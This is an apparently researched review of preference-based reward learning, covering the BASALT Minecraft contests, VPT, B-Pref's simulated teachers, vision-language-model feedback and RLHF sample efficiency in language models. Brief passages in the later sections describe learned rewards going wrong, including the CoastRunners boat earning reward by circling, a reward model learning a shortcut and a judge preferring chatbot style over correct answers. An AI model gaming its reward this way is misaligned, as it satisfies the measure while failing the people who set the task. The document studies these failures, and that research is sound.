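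The reward model learned to predict these labels with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks. But training on its scores didn't visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted the version that had learned only by imitation. They suspected that the clips were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task. A network can tell a skilled player from one acting at random by how they move, without learning anything about waterfalls. The team thought real human judgements would probably have worked better. The organisers gave them the prize for creative research.

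None of the top teams used the ten hours of live human feedback on offer. One reason may be that teams had trouble telling whether a change to their agent was an improvement. They had no reward function to check against, and the public leaderboard was based on so few judgements that the final ranking came out completely different. Shah and colleagues thought that another round of judging could plausibly have reversed even the final order of the top three.

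### 2022: four ways to use VPT

The 2022 leaderboard included two expert players and an agent that acted at random, for comparison. This is a selection from it:

| Player | Average | House | Animal pen | Waterfall | Cave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.34 | 2.46 | 2.42 | 2.52 |
| Human 1 | 2.17 | 2.28 | 2.52 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 1.11 | 0.28 | 1.21 | 0.31 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.10 | 0.56 |
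| voggite | 0.06 | −0.18 | −0.20 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Baseline | −0.32 | −0.42 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.36 | −0.41 | −0.32 | −0.35 |
| KABasalt | −0.38 | −0.31 | −0.41 | −0.23 | −0.57 |
| Random | −1.35 | −1.16 | −1.14 | −1.29 | −1.80 |

GoUp won $7,000 for first place. The team noticed that in every task the agent has to walk around, find a suitable spot or object, and then do something there. The team used VPT, fine-tuned on the cave demonstrations, to move the agent around. Other networks, trained on about 26,000 images that the team labelled by hand, recognised caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops.

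Scripts controlled much of the agent's other behavior. Before the agent built a house, one script checked whether the ground was really flat, tried to level it by digging or placing blocks, and sent the agent elsewhere if that failed. The agent then built the pillars, walls and doors with fixed sequences of actions, using lines in the image to keep itself facing the right way.

This design is close to the one KAIROS won with in 2021, except that VPT replaces a navigation network trained from scratch. KAIROS stood out only on the waterfall task, while GoUp led the other teams on three of the four tasks. VPT may have contributed to the difference, but the two teams also wrote different scripts, and GoUp led on the house task largely because of its building scripts.

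UniTeam, which came second, had its agent copy the demonstrators directly. The team used VPT to turn short stretches of the recordings into lists of numbers. The agent compared its current situation with these, found the closest match and repeated what the player had done next. It searched again when its situation had drifted too far from the recorded one, or after 128 steps (6.4 seconds of play). VPT helped the agent recognise similar situations but didn't choose the actions. UniTeam had the best score of any team on the cave task.

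The third-placed team, voggite, worked on improving the baseline. It ran all the demonstrations through VPT once, saved the model's internal representations and trained a much smaller network on them, which let the team test ideas quickly. The team gave rare actions more weight in training so that pouring the water would not get lost among the 1,700 or so frames of an average waterfall demonstration. It also wrote rules by hand for what should follow certain actions. For example, once the agent had used its bucket, it was supposed to climb down the mountain and take the picture.

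KAIROS returned with an entry much closer to what the organisers intended. The agent practised the tasks while people compared videos of its attempts, and a reward model attached to VPT learned from their choices using the Bradley-Terry formula. The team combined this reward with IQ-Learn, the method obsidian had used the year before. They also added penalties to keep the agent close to the demonstrations and to limit how much its behaviour changed in each training round.

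It scored −0.36, slightly below the baseline. KABasalt, which also aimed to train a reward model on preferences, scored −0.38 after putting much of its effort into making VPT work with existing reinforcement learning software. Both scores are too close to the baseline to show that either method was worse than plain imitation, but neither was clearly better.

The organisers had anticipated that good research might not score well, so they let five advisers each award $1,000 to the entry whose ideas that adviser liked best. Two chose UniTeam, two chose KABasalt and one chose KAIROS.

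### Better agents or different judges?

Milani and colleagues report that all the 2022 solutions could find their way around the Minecraft world. The solutions differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and whether their actions formed a coherent sequence. In 2021, even the cave task was hard, though it requires little more than walking and looking. VPT is a likely reason for the improvement.

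The improvement in building is less clear. On the house task, every 2022 team except GoUp scored between −0.52 and 0.04, while the human players scored about 2.3. House scores were also close together in 2021. Pretraining on thousands of hours of video evidently didn't give most teams an agent that could build a convincing house, even with 778 demonstrations of house-building.

The judges also called fewer draws, down from 80% of comparisons in 2021 to 28% for caves, 31% for waterfalls and 44% for both animal pens and houses in 2022. If two agents wander about and accomplish nothing, a judge has little reason to prefer either, so fewer draws could mean that more agents were getting something done.

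But Milani and colleagues acknowledged that the change of judges could explain the difference. The new judges had to pass a test on Minecraft and write at least 100 characters to justify each verdict. The questionnaire also asked them about particular parts of the task, such as which player had chosen the better place for a waterfall. The organisers then threw out 417 answers that looked careless, such as those with copied or irrelevant text.

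The human players and the random agent would also have reduced the share of draws. A judge comparing an expert building a house with a program pressing random keys usually won't call it a draw. The 2021 leaderboard included neither, so the share of draws could have fallen even if the teams' agents had been the same.

The extra players also affected the scores. In 2021, a score of zero was the average of the ten teams and the baseline. The eleven teams on the 2022 leaderboard averaged −0.12, so the organisers must have included the two experts in the average. Without the experts and the random agent, GoUp's 0.73 would have been higher, so the winners' scores aren't even a rough guide to how far each was ahead of its rivals. The new controls also make it hard to match agents from the two years against each other, because the 2021 agents never learned to open an inventory and craft with a mouse.

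### A $100,000 prize for human-level play

The 2022 contest had one prize that didn't depend on the strength of the other entries. AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* describes the Blue Sky award, $100,000 for reaching human level on at least three of the four tasks. An agent would count as human-level on a task if judges preferred its attempts to human demonstrations at least half the time. If several teams qualified, they would split the money equally.

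VPT's success at finding diamonds made this sound achievable. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI considered the agent equal to the average human at the task. In a 2022 online forum discussion, one writer claimed that VPT had learned to play Minecraft as well as expert humans. One of the BASALT organisers replied that this seemed wildly wrong, and asked whether the writer expected someone to win the Blue Sky award. The organiser argued that if VPT played at that level, it would already have the skills for any BASALT task, and fine-tuning would only have to bring them out.

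After reading up on the contest, the writer replaced the claim with a narrower one about VPT's ability to craft diamond tools. They put the chance that a team would claim the award at about 20%, or about 60% with another year of research, no restrictions on methods and as much computing as VPT's pretraining had used. The organiser thought both figures reasonable but doubted that VPT was especially good at planning, because it might have memorised people's most common strategies.

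No team came close to winning the $100,000 Blue Sky award. GoUp did best on waterfalls, where it scored 1.21 against 1.94 for the weaker of the two experts. On animal pens it scored 0.28, while both experts scored around 2.5. The contest report lists main prizes, research prizes and awards for helping other entrants, but no Blue Sky award, so the money evidently went unclaimed.

This outcome supports the organiser's view that VPT did not play like an expert, but it doesn't settle what VPT could have done with more training, which was the case the writer rated at 60%. Four days on one graphics processor is very little for adapting a model of that size to four tasks. *BEDD* describes VPT as difficult to fine-tune for this reason, and the program it provides for new researchers trains on VPT's internal representations, much as voggite did.

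### Turning the contest into a dataset

In 2023, the organisers released the recordings and verdicts as the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset, or BEDD. It covers 17 players: 13 teams' agents, the baseline, the random agent and the two experts. A new agent can be compared fairly with these players only if it plays in the same Minecraft worlds and sees only the screen.

The demonstrations consist of 13,928 videos totaling 361 hours. (The 2022 contest report put the recordings at over 600 hours.) BEDD counts 95% of the attempts as successes, but this means only that the player ended the attempt instead of dying or running out of time. One cave search ended in under two seconds, probably through a misclick. In 67 others, the player found a cave but went on to explore it and look for more instead of ending the attempt. Training on those recordings would teach an agent to keep going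 after it had finished the task.

The other half of BEDD consists of 3,049 comparisons, which took the judges 273 hours. Collecting them cost $14,849, or about $870 for each of the 17 players, compared with the organisers' earlier estimate of $100 per entry. The extra money bought more detailed data, as each comparison includes the winner, a written reason and answers to specific questions about what the players did.

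The waterfall task was GoUp's best. According to those answers, the agent made a waterfall nearly as often as the human players did, but the judges rated it well below them on everything else, including the choice of location and the quality of the picture. A test that checked only for a waterfall would have put the agent close to human level, although the instructions were to make a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it.

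On the cave task, GoUp's agent was reasonably good at searching and at reaching places where caves were likely, but it struggled to find one. Milani and colleagues suggest that the cave detector may have limited its performance. GoUp had trained the detector on 10,000 labelled images and used VPT only for walking, so the weak point was probably something the team had added to VPT.

Researchers can also use the detailed questions to check the judges. Milani and colleagues advise looking at the random agent's scores, which should be poor on every question except the one about harm to the village. An agent that accomplishes nothing is also unlikely to damage a house or steal anyone's animals.

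## How much human feedback does pretraining save in games and robot control?

BASALT's leaderboard ignored how much feedback each team used, so the contest can't show how much feedback VPT saved. To find out, researchers would need to train two copies of an agent, one pretrained and one not, with 100 labels, then 1,000, then 10,000, and plot performance against the number of labels. If the copy without pretraining needed 5,000 labels to succeed in half its attempts and the pretrained copy needed 500, pretraining would have saved 90% of the labels at that level of performance. It may save more or less at other levels, since the two curves can have different shapes or even cross.

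Both copies should also get the same amount of compute after pretraining, because an agent can improve without new labels by practising longer against the same reward model. Pretraining labels, such as the 2,000 clips hand-labelled for STEVE-1, should be counted separately because the same labels serve every task the model is later used for.

The number of labels is only a rough measure of human effort. When Christiano and colleagues varied clip length, the reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. With very short clips, people needed a while just to understand the situation, so the team chose the shortest clips for which judging time grew roughly in proportion to length.

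### Label counts without a pretrained model

Christiano's simulated robots came close to robots trained on the true reward after 700 comparisons per task. With 1,400 comparisons answered by a program, they slightly outperformed those robots, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for the behaviour that leads up to success.

In Atari, agents were trained on 5,500 human comparisons per game. On most games, these worked about as well as the same number of comparisons made by a program, or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer of the program's comparisons. In Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Human comparisons sometimes worked better than the program's, as in the racing game Enduro. An agent acting at random rarely passes another car there, so it seldom earns any reward.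 The human judges favoured any progress towards passing, which gave the agent something to learn from earlier in training.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. Cutting the labels by 90% would only have halved the total, so they saw diminishing returns in reducing feedback further. That argument depends on each judgement taking three to five seconds. The BASALT judges took more than five minutes per comparison, and at that rate 5,000 comparisons would take about 450 hours.

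Early work gave the agent a head start by showing it demonstrations before asking for preferences. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combining the two beat imitation alone in seven of nine games and reached superhuman scores in two, without using the game's reward. These demonstrations count as human feedback, unlike the YouTube videos used in VPT.

### Teachers that make mistakes on purpose

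Before 2021, the programs that stood in for people in these experiments usually answered perfectly according to the true reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around programs that answer imperfectly. It has two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, and six simulated teachers:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with more true reward |
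| Noisy | Picks the better clip more often when the gap in reward is larger |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer one time in ten |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |
| Skipping | Refuses to answer when neither clip shows good enough behaviour |
| Equal | Calls the pair a tie when the rewards are close |

The noisy and short-sighted teachers come from one extended version of the Bradley-Terry formula:

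P(teacher prefers A) = exp(β × S(A)) / [exp(β × S(A)) + exp(β × S(B))]

S(A) = sum over the steps t of clip A of γ^(H − t) × r_t

Here r_t is the true reward at step t and H is the number of steps in the clip. The constant β sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. For a gap of 1 between S(A) and S(B), the teacher picks the better clip 50% of the time if β is 0, 73% if it is 1 and 95% if it is 3. The constant γ sets how strongly the teacher favors later steps. At the benchmark's setting of 0.9, the first step of a 25-step clip counts 8% as much as the last.

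For the walking tasks, Lee and colleagues measured performance as a fraction of what the same kind of agent achieves with the true reward:

normalised return = average return with preferences / average return with the true reward

For the robot arm, the measure was the success rate. The tests were repeated with budgets of 500 to 2,000 comparisons for walking and 10,000 or 20,000 for the robot arm.

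The two methods tested learned fairly efficiently from the oracle teacher, which always picked a winner, and from teachers that skipped questions or called ties, but they often did badly when the teacher could give wrong answers. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, agents learned more from the teachers that skipped questions or called ties than from the oracle. Asking about pairs where the reward model's predictions were uncertain also helped.

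PEBBLE, the better of the two methods, has its own kind of pretraining, which rewards the agent for reaching varied situations before collecting any human feedback. An agent that starts by moving at random produces clips that look much the same, so a teacher's answers about them convey very little. PEBBLE's pretraining uses no human data, but it suggests one way that a behavioural prior could save labels, by giving people clips different enough to compare usefully from the start.

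Researchers still use these teachers. *RIME* (2024), which develops a method for learning from unreliable answers, adopted B-Pref's definitions, including its rule for ties. The equal teacher calls a tie when the rewards of two clips differ by less than a tenth of what the current agent earns on average over the same length of time. The teacher therefore treats larger differences as ties as the agent improves.

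The simulated mistakes are simpler than human ones. The mistaken teacher's errors are random, so more labels can outweigh them. But if everyone misunderstands a confusing clip in the same way, as may have happened with Qbert, more labels won't help.

### Adjusting the goal and leaving the agent alone

If a pretrained agent can already do what a person wants, the feedback only has to bring that behaviour out. *Preference Goal Tuning* (Zhao, Lian and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works without changing the agent's network. It used two Minecraft agents, STEVE-1 and GROOT, which turn an instruction into a list of 512 numbers, called a goal vector, and then act on it. The network that chooses GROOT's actions has 86 million parameters, all of which stayed fixed.

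The process starts with an ordinary instruction. The agent attempts the task many times, and a person or a program marks the best recordings as good and the worst as bad. Zhao and colleagues describe the number of recordings as on the order of 100, though their list of settings gives 180 good and 180 bad ones per task. The training program pairs good recordings with bad ones at random and adjusts the goal vector to make this penalty, averaged over the pairs, as small as possible:

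penalty = −log σ(β × [G(good) − G(bad)])

G(recording) = sum over steps t of log [π(a_t | s_t, g) / π(a_t | s_t, g₀)]

In these formulas, s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is the agent's action, and π is the probability the agent gives to that action. The original goal vector is g₀ and the adjusted one is g. G is positive if g makes the recorded actions more likely overall than g₀ does, and negative if it makes them less likely. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a probability, and β, which the team set to 0.6, controls how strongly the preferences count.

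At the start g equals g₀, so both values of G are zero and the penalty is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose the adjusted vector makes the actions in the good recording 7.4 times as likely, for a G of 2, and those in the bad recording about a third as likely, for a G of −1. The difference is 3 and σ(0.6 × 3) is 0.86, so the penalty falls to −log 0.86, or 0.15.

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with β × G in place of the reward model's score, so there is no need to train a separate reward model. Researchers developed this approach, called direct preference optimisation, for language models. It works in Minecraft without a model of the game because the game's response to a given action doesn't depend on the agent's goal vector. The probabilities of those responses are therefore the same in the top and bottom of each ratio and cancel out.

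Including the bad recordings made a large difference on a task where GROOT had to mine obsidian. Tuning the vector to imitate only the good recordings cut the success rate from 42.0% to 18.2%, while using both good and bad recordings raised it to 57.2%.

Across 17 tasks, the average relative improvement was 72.0% for GROOT and 81.6% for STEVE-1. A few tasks that the agents had nearly always failed account for much of these averages, and the medians were lower, at 34% and 30%. GROOT's biggest gain, 517%, came from a task where its success rate rose from 1.2% to 7.4%. Both STEVE-1 figures leave out two tasks where it scored zero before and after. STEVE-1 got worse on one task, dropping from 2.9% to 1.0%.

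The team also tested the tuned vectors under changed conditions, such as a new starting place, a different landscape or another tool. The average gains there were 73.8% for GROOT and 36.9% for STEVE-1. On six tasks, they compared this approach with full fine-tuning, which uses the same preferences to change GROOT's whole network. Adjusting only the goal gave results 13.4% better on average under changed conditions. These are the success rates for two of the six tasks:

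| Task | Conditions | Before | Full fine-tuning | Goal vector only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining obsidian | As in training | 42.0% | 62.2% | 57.2% |
| Mining obsidian | Changed | 4.2% | 6.0% | 8.2% |
| Using a tool on a pumpkin | As in training | 48.3% | 58.4% | 57.8% |
| Using a tool on a pumpkin | Changed | 16.6% | 22.2% | 25.8% |

A fully fine-tuned network can memorise details of the training worlds, which helps only while those details stay the same. Freezing the network is one remedy. Another is LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, which reached 10.6% on obsidian under changed conditions.

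Almost none of these preferences came from people. Minecraft logged a reward for each task, and the team marked the recordings with the most reward as good and those with the least as bad. They left out building tasks, including anything like BASALT's house-building task, because the game gives no reward for them. People labelled recordings only for hill climbing, marking 40 as good and 40 as bad. GROOT's TrueSkill rating rose from 24.8 to 26.0, but each rating had a standard deviation of about 0.9, so the improvement could be chance.

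The method also needs an agent that sometimes succeeds, because otherwise the recordings contain no good examples to learn from. An agent without pretraining would usually produce only failures, and Zhao and colleagues didn't include one. Their results therefore show what a few hundred labels can add to a pretrained agent, but not how many labels pretraining saved.

### A console-game agent, with and without pretraining

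In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) compared a pretrained agent with one trained from scratch. They used Bleeding Edge, an Xbox game in which two teams of four fight each other. At the start of a match, players run across a small island to one of three pads that launch them into the main area. They wanted the agent to choose a particular pad every time.

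A network trained on 9,875 hours of recorded matches to imitate the players reached one of three pads in 56% of its attempts, usually the middle one. An agent acting at random never reached any. After further imitation training on 300 successful runs, 100 to each pad, the network reached a pad 89% of the time and had no strong preference among them.

To teach the agent a preference, Jelley and colleagues recorded new runs and had a program compare them. The program ranked runs that reached the chosen pad highest, followed by runs that reached another pad and then runs that reached none. If two runs had the same outcome, it ranked the shorter one higher. A reward model trained on about 100 of these comparisons predicted the program's choices on new runs with over 90% accuracy. The team estimated that a person could make 100 such comparisons in less than an hour.

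Pretraining probably helped here, because the reward model used the pretrained agent's internal representations of the screen. A reward model that used a random mixture of the pixels was less accurate at every number of comparisons tested. That is a weak baseline, though, and a fairer one would have learned its own representation of the screen from the comparisons.

Going from 100 comparisons to the largest set, about 500,000, would add much less human work than it appears to, because the program counted every possible pair of runs. It needed only about 15 runs for 100 comparisons and 1,000 runs for 500,000. A person could rank 1,000 runs with fewer than 9,000 comparisons by using a standard sorting procedure, and a computer could fill in the rest.

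Finally, the agent practised for 9,600 attempts, about a day of play, with the reward model scoring each one. It learned to go left reliably, but when the team wanted it to go right, it succeeded only about 40% of the time. Players can start in four places, and only 1% of the agent's successful runs to the right had begun on the right-hand side, so it hardly ever earned the reward in the half of its attempts that started there. To fix this, the team first had the agent imitate the 20% of recorded runs that the reward model scored highest. After this step and the same amount of practice, the agent went to the chosen pad almost every time in either direction.

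An agent that learned only from the 300 successful runs, without first pretraining on the 9,875 hours, failed to reach any pad in about 20% of attempts, twice the pretrained agent's failure rate. If it missed a pad and hit the wall behind, it kept running into the wall. The pretrained agent sometimes turned round and tried again, although none of the 300 runs showed how to do that.

After preference training, the pretrained agent was much better at going left than the agent without pretraining, but worse at going right. Both agents had reward models trained on the full 500,000 comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show which would have done better with only 100. There is still reason to expect some saving, because the pretrained agent already went left in over 30% of its runs, compared with under 10% for the other. To collect 30 examples of going left, someone would need to watch about 100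 runs by the pretrained agent or at least 300 by the other.

### When a model supplies the preferences

Vision-language models, which handle both images and text, learn something about what an open drawer looks like during pretraining. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used such models in place of human labellers for seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, folding a cloth and straightening a rope. People supplied a one-line description of each goal but no preference labels.

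A program picks two images from the agent's practice and prompts the model to describe them and compare how well they meet the goal. It then prompts the model to choose the better image or state no preference. The program discards the pairs with no preference and uses the rest to train a reward model in the usual way. Asking for comparisons worked better than asking the model to score each image from 0 to 1. When scoring images of the drawer, the model probably gave zero so often that the reward model learned to predict zero every time.

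On six of the seven tasks, the agents did at least as well as agents trained on preferences from the true reward. But the researchers had made the job easier. For the three robot-arm tasks, they started the gripper near the object, moved the camera to give a clear view and made the robot transparent in the images. The agents didn't have to rely on images to act, because the simulator gave them the positions of objects. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4V for the cloth task because Google's Gemini-Pro did badly on it.

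Each robot-arm task had a budget of 20,000 queries to the vision-language model, the same as B-Pref's largest budget. The model made labels easier to get, but the agent did not learn from fewer of them. A person would need 17 to 28 hours to give 20,000 answers at three to five seconds each.

*Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) applies the same labelling to existing robot data. The method trains a reward model on the labels, then uses it to learn a policy without further practice by the robot.

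More recent methods try to reduce the number of queries, because large vision-language models are slow and charge for each one. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, let a small, fast model answer first. It measures how closely each frame matches the written goal and prefers the clip with the higher total. The system then checks each answer against the reward model it is training:

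- If the reward model roughly agrees, the system keeps the answer.
- If the reward model strongly disagrees, the system reverses the answer.
- In between, it can ask a person or a large vision-language model, up to a fixed budget.

The expert answers also improve the small model, so it needs less help later. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the system matched or beat PEBBLE with 50% to 80% fewer expert answers. When the team reused the improved small model on a related task, the total saving rose to between 75% and 90%. Of these results, this comes closest to a proper measurement of feedback efficiency, because it compares the number of labels needed for similar performance. But the figures cover the whole system, not just the pretrained model, and part of the saving comes from the method for sorting answers.

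*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model's preferences more cautiously. The preferences train a network that rates how promising each situation is. The agent earns a bonus when it moves to a better-rated situation and loses reward when it moves back. In the simplest version, without discounting, the bonuses around a closed loop add up to zero, so an agent can't gain reward by circling as the boat in CoastRunners did. The bonus only guides the agent, so the task still needs its own reward for success. In a simulated kitchen, which was harder for the model to make out, the researchers had to add a task description to the prompt to get accurate labels.

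By October 2026, robots were learning from vision-language models' preferences outside simulation. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that these models often decline to choose when two images are hard to tell apart, which wastes the query. Its system picks pairs that are both informative and easy to distinguish. The robot starts with a reward written by the model, then moves to one learned from preferences. The system reached an average success rate of 88.9% on robot-arm benchmarks, 23.3 percentage points above the methods it was compared with. A two-armed wheeled robot, Mobile ALOHA, also learned three tasks entirely through real-world practice.

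These methods remove most of the human labelling when a sentence can specify the goal almost completely, as "open the drawer" does. A sentence can also describe BASALT's house task, but it doesn't determine which of two houses fits the village better, and none of these experiments tested that kind of judgement.

### Finding the errors in a learned reward

Simulated control tasks are a poor test of whether an agent can work out what people want, because a model can now get the goal from one line of text. They are still useful for studying how learned rewards go wrong, because researchers can compare the learned reward with the true one at every step.

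Wang and colleagues checked both the labels and the reward model. They sorted pairs of images by how much the two differed in real progress on the task, and found that the vision-language model made more mistakes when the difference was small. They then plotted the learned reward over the course of a perfect run. The reward generally rose as the task progressed, but it was noisy, with many small peaks where an agent could get stuck. On one task, sweeping a cube into a hole, the reward wasn't highest at the point of most progress.

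In the console game, researchers knew the true preference, so they could detect a fault that the success rate alone would have hidden. When the goal was the right-hand pad, the reward model that used a random mixture of pixels got worse with more data, and its accuracy fell to about 20%, far below chance. Jelley and colleagues suspect that it learned to prefer short runs from one starting place, because 84% of the successful runs to the right began there. In BASALT, a judge could have seen that such an agent failed, but nobody could have checked how accurately its reward model ranked thousands of other attempts.

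The true reward can be flawed, because a person wrote it. In the cube task, the agent trained on the vision-language model's preferences did better than the one trained on preferences from the true reward. Wang and colleagues think this is because the written reward includes a bonus for grasping the cube, which isn't necessary for sweeping it into the hole. Christiano and colleagues had to change the rewards for their robot tasks by removing a penalty for using too much force, because people watching a video can't see how hard a motor is working. Without that change, a reward model could have agreed with every human answer and still scored badly on the benchmark.

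## How much feedback do language models need, and do their benchmarks still tell methods apart?

In 2020, OpenAI applied Christiano's comparison method to summaries of Reddit posts. After training on about 65,000 comparisons, the model wrote summaries that people preferred to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%.

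InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, extended the method to requests of all kinds. Contractors wrote model answers to about 13,000 prompts. They also ranked four to nine of the language model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the contractors supplied between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training.

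The feedback taught the small model that people who ask a question want an answer. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, and on the web a question is often followed by another question. The feedback can't have made the small model more knowledgeable than GPT-3, which is more than 100 times its size.

### A thousand examples, or none

If feedback mostly selects which of a model's existing abilities it uses, a small amount should have a large effect. In the LIMA study, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a language model gains its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that later training determines which style and format it uses. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues trained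 a pretrained model to follow instructions well with only 1,000 examples. Lin and colleagues (2024) got pretrained models to follow instructions without further training, by putting an explanation and a few examples in the prompt.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that such studies mostly judged chat, where style matters a lot. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a particular task. They checked the answers for correctness and had GPT-4o choose between them using LIMA's judging instructions.

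| Task | Measure | Trained on LIMA's examples | Trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | Correct answers | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| School maths | Preferred by GPT-4o | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions | Correct answers | 21% | 36% |
| Multi-step questions | Preferred by GPT-4o | 20% | 57% |

On maths, the judge nearly always preferred the model that was usually wrong, because that model answered like a chatbot. An evaluation based only on such preferences would have supported the hypothesis.

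Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of examples. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 4, doubling the accuracy would take 16 times as many examples. About 100 examples were enough to fix most formatting errors, while reasoning errors kept falling as more examples were added.

More examples can help with style too. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters to answer adults and children differently. It beat the original model in 57.9% of decided comparisons after training on 500 demonstrations, and in 79.0% after training on 4,000. GPT-5.1, not humans, wrote the demonstrations, and another language model judged the comparisons.

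Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that the two sides disagree partly because nobody had defined "superficial". They propose measuring how much information someone has to add to a model to reach a given score:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given model θ

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or adjusted weights, all compressed. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the team looked for short programs that worked. The untuned models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school maths problems. With a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, the largest model solved 72.2%. With about 150 kilobytes it solved 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on that.

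This definition is consistent with both results, because a model can need only a few hundred bytes of information to reach a good score and far more to reach its best one. SmolLM3, the smallest model tested, stopped improving on the maths problems only when the program reached about 6 gigabytes. After its developers' own post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining), anything beyond about a kilobyte made little difference. Part of this reduction in the information needed may be due to the post-training data, which included training problems for the same test.

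A short program can still take many labels to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program but not the data used to find it, so a one-line prompt would count as short even if someone had picked it by trying hundreds of prompts on thousands of graded answers.

The team also compared a pretrained network with the same network started from random weights, which robotics researchers seldom do. The 7-billion-parameter model's best score on the maths problems was 67.6% with pretraining and 1.1% without. The random network could not have matched the pretrained one with any amount of the fine-tuning data the team had, so it makes no sense to say that pretraining saved some percentage of the examples. For language models, the useful question is how much feedback one method saves over another when both start from the same pretrained model.

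### Choosing which answers to compare

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Every method started from the same model, which had already learned from demonstrations, and drew on the same 200,000 prompts covering writing, coding, maths and other subjects. For each prompt, the model wrote two answers, and the feedback was a single choice between them.

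The standard offline method first collects all the choices between the original model's answers, then trains a reward model on them, and finally trains the language model against that reward model. The online method updates both models after every 64 choices, so later choices are between answers the improved model would give. Christiano's team had also found, using Pong in 2017, that it helps to collect feedback as the model learns.

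Online training has a known problem, which is that performance eventually collapses. The team prevented this with a small change to the training signal:

signal = p − 1/2 + ε

Here p is the reward model's estimate of the chance that an answer beats the other one. Without ε, an answer with a 60% chance gets a signal of +0.1, which makes it more likely in future, and an answer with a 40% chance gets −0.1. The small positive constant ε raises every signal.

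The most efficient method also chose which answers to compare. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model each predicted the winner of every pair. The system then requested feedback on the pair where their predictions varied most. For a prompt asking whether a passage about drinking water was positive or negative, the most useful pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", and the least useful was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", since choosing between those two conveys almost nothing.

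This method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline method with 200,000. Earlier work on active choice had reported needing two to five times less feedback, on a narrower range of prompts. Asghari and colleagues also predict that their method with a million choices would match the offline method with a billion. That prediction comes from extrapolating fitted curves, and the offline curve is extended to 5,000 times the size of the largest experiment.

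A simulator, rather than people, made all of these choices. It used a reward model, built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, to score the two answers, then picked a winner at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. The same simulator evaluated the final models, so the tenfold saving shows how quickly a method can learn the simulator's preferences. People might be less consistent, or wrong in ways that don't average out.

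The count of choices also leaves out some of the help the methods received. The researchers used 1,000 separate prompts to tune their settings, and for the offline method they kept whichever saved version of the model the simulator rated highest on those prompts. Shah had made the same complaint about Atari.

Other researchers choose pairs by different rules. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours pairs with nearly equal rewards, because they are the most ambiguous. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these pairs are also the most informative. The information a choice carries about the reward gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first answer wins. That product is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.05 when one answer has a 95% chance of winning.

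But "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." are also nearly equal, and the value of comparing them depends on whether the system has already learned that. If all 100 networks give the first answer a 50% chance of being chosen, their predictions have a variance of zero and there is nothing to learn. If half of them say 10% and the other half 90%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16 and the choice will show which half is wrong.

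*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) chooses pairs of answers based on how much their labels should improve the final language model, rather than how accurately the labels capture people's preferences. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) chooses pairs using running estimates of answer quality and reports strong results from fewer annotations across several tasks and training methods.

Demonstrations can also be used for more than imitation. Wiliński and colleagues imitated them and also inferred a reward from them. They described each answer by eight numbers, including its length and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained a simple classifier to tell the demonstrations from the model's own answers. They then trained the model to produce answers that the classifier labelled as demonstrations. This raised its win rate from 79.0% to 85.8% with 4,000 demonstrations and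 from 57.9% to 65.5% with 500. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores came from a language model nine times as large, so part of the gain depends on what that model had learned from other people's data.

### Scoring the reward model by itself

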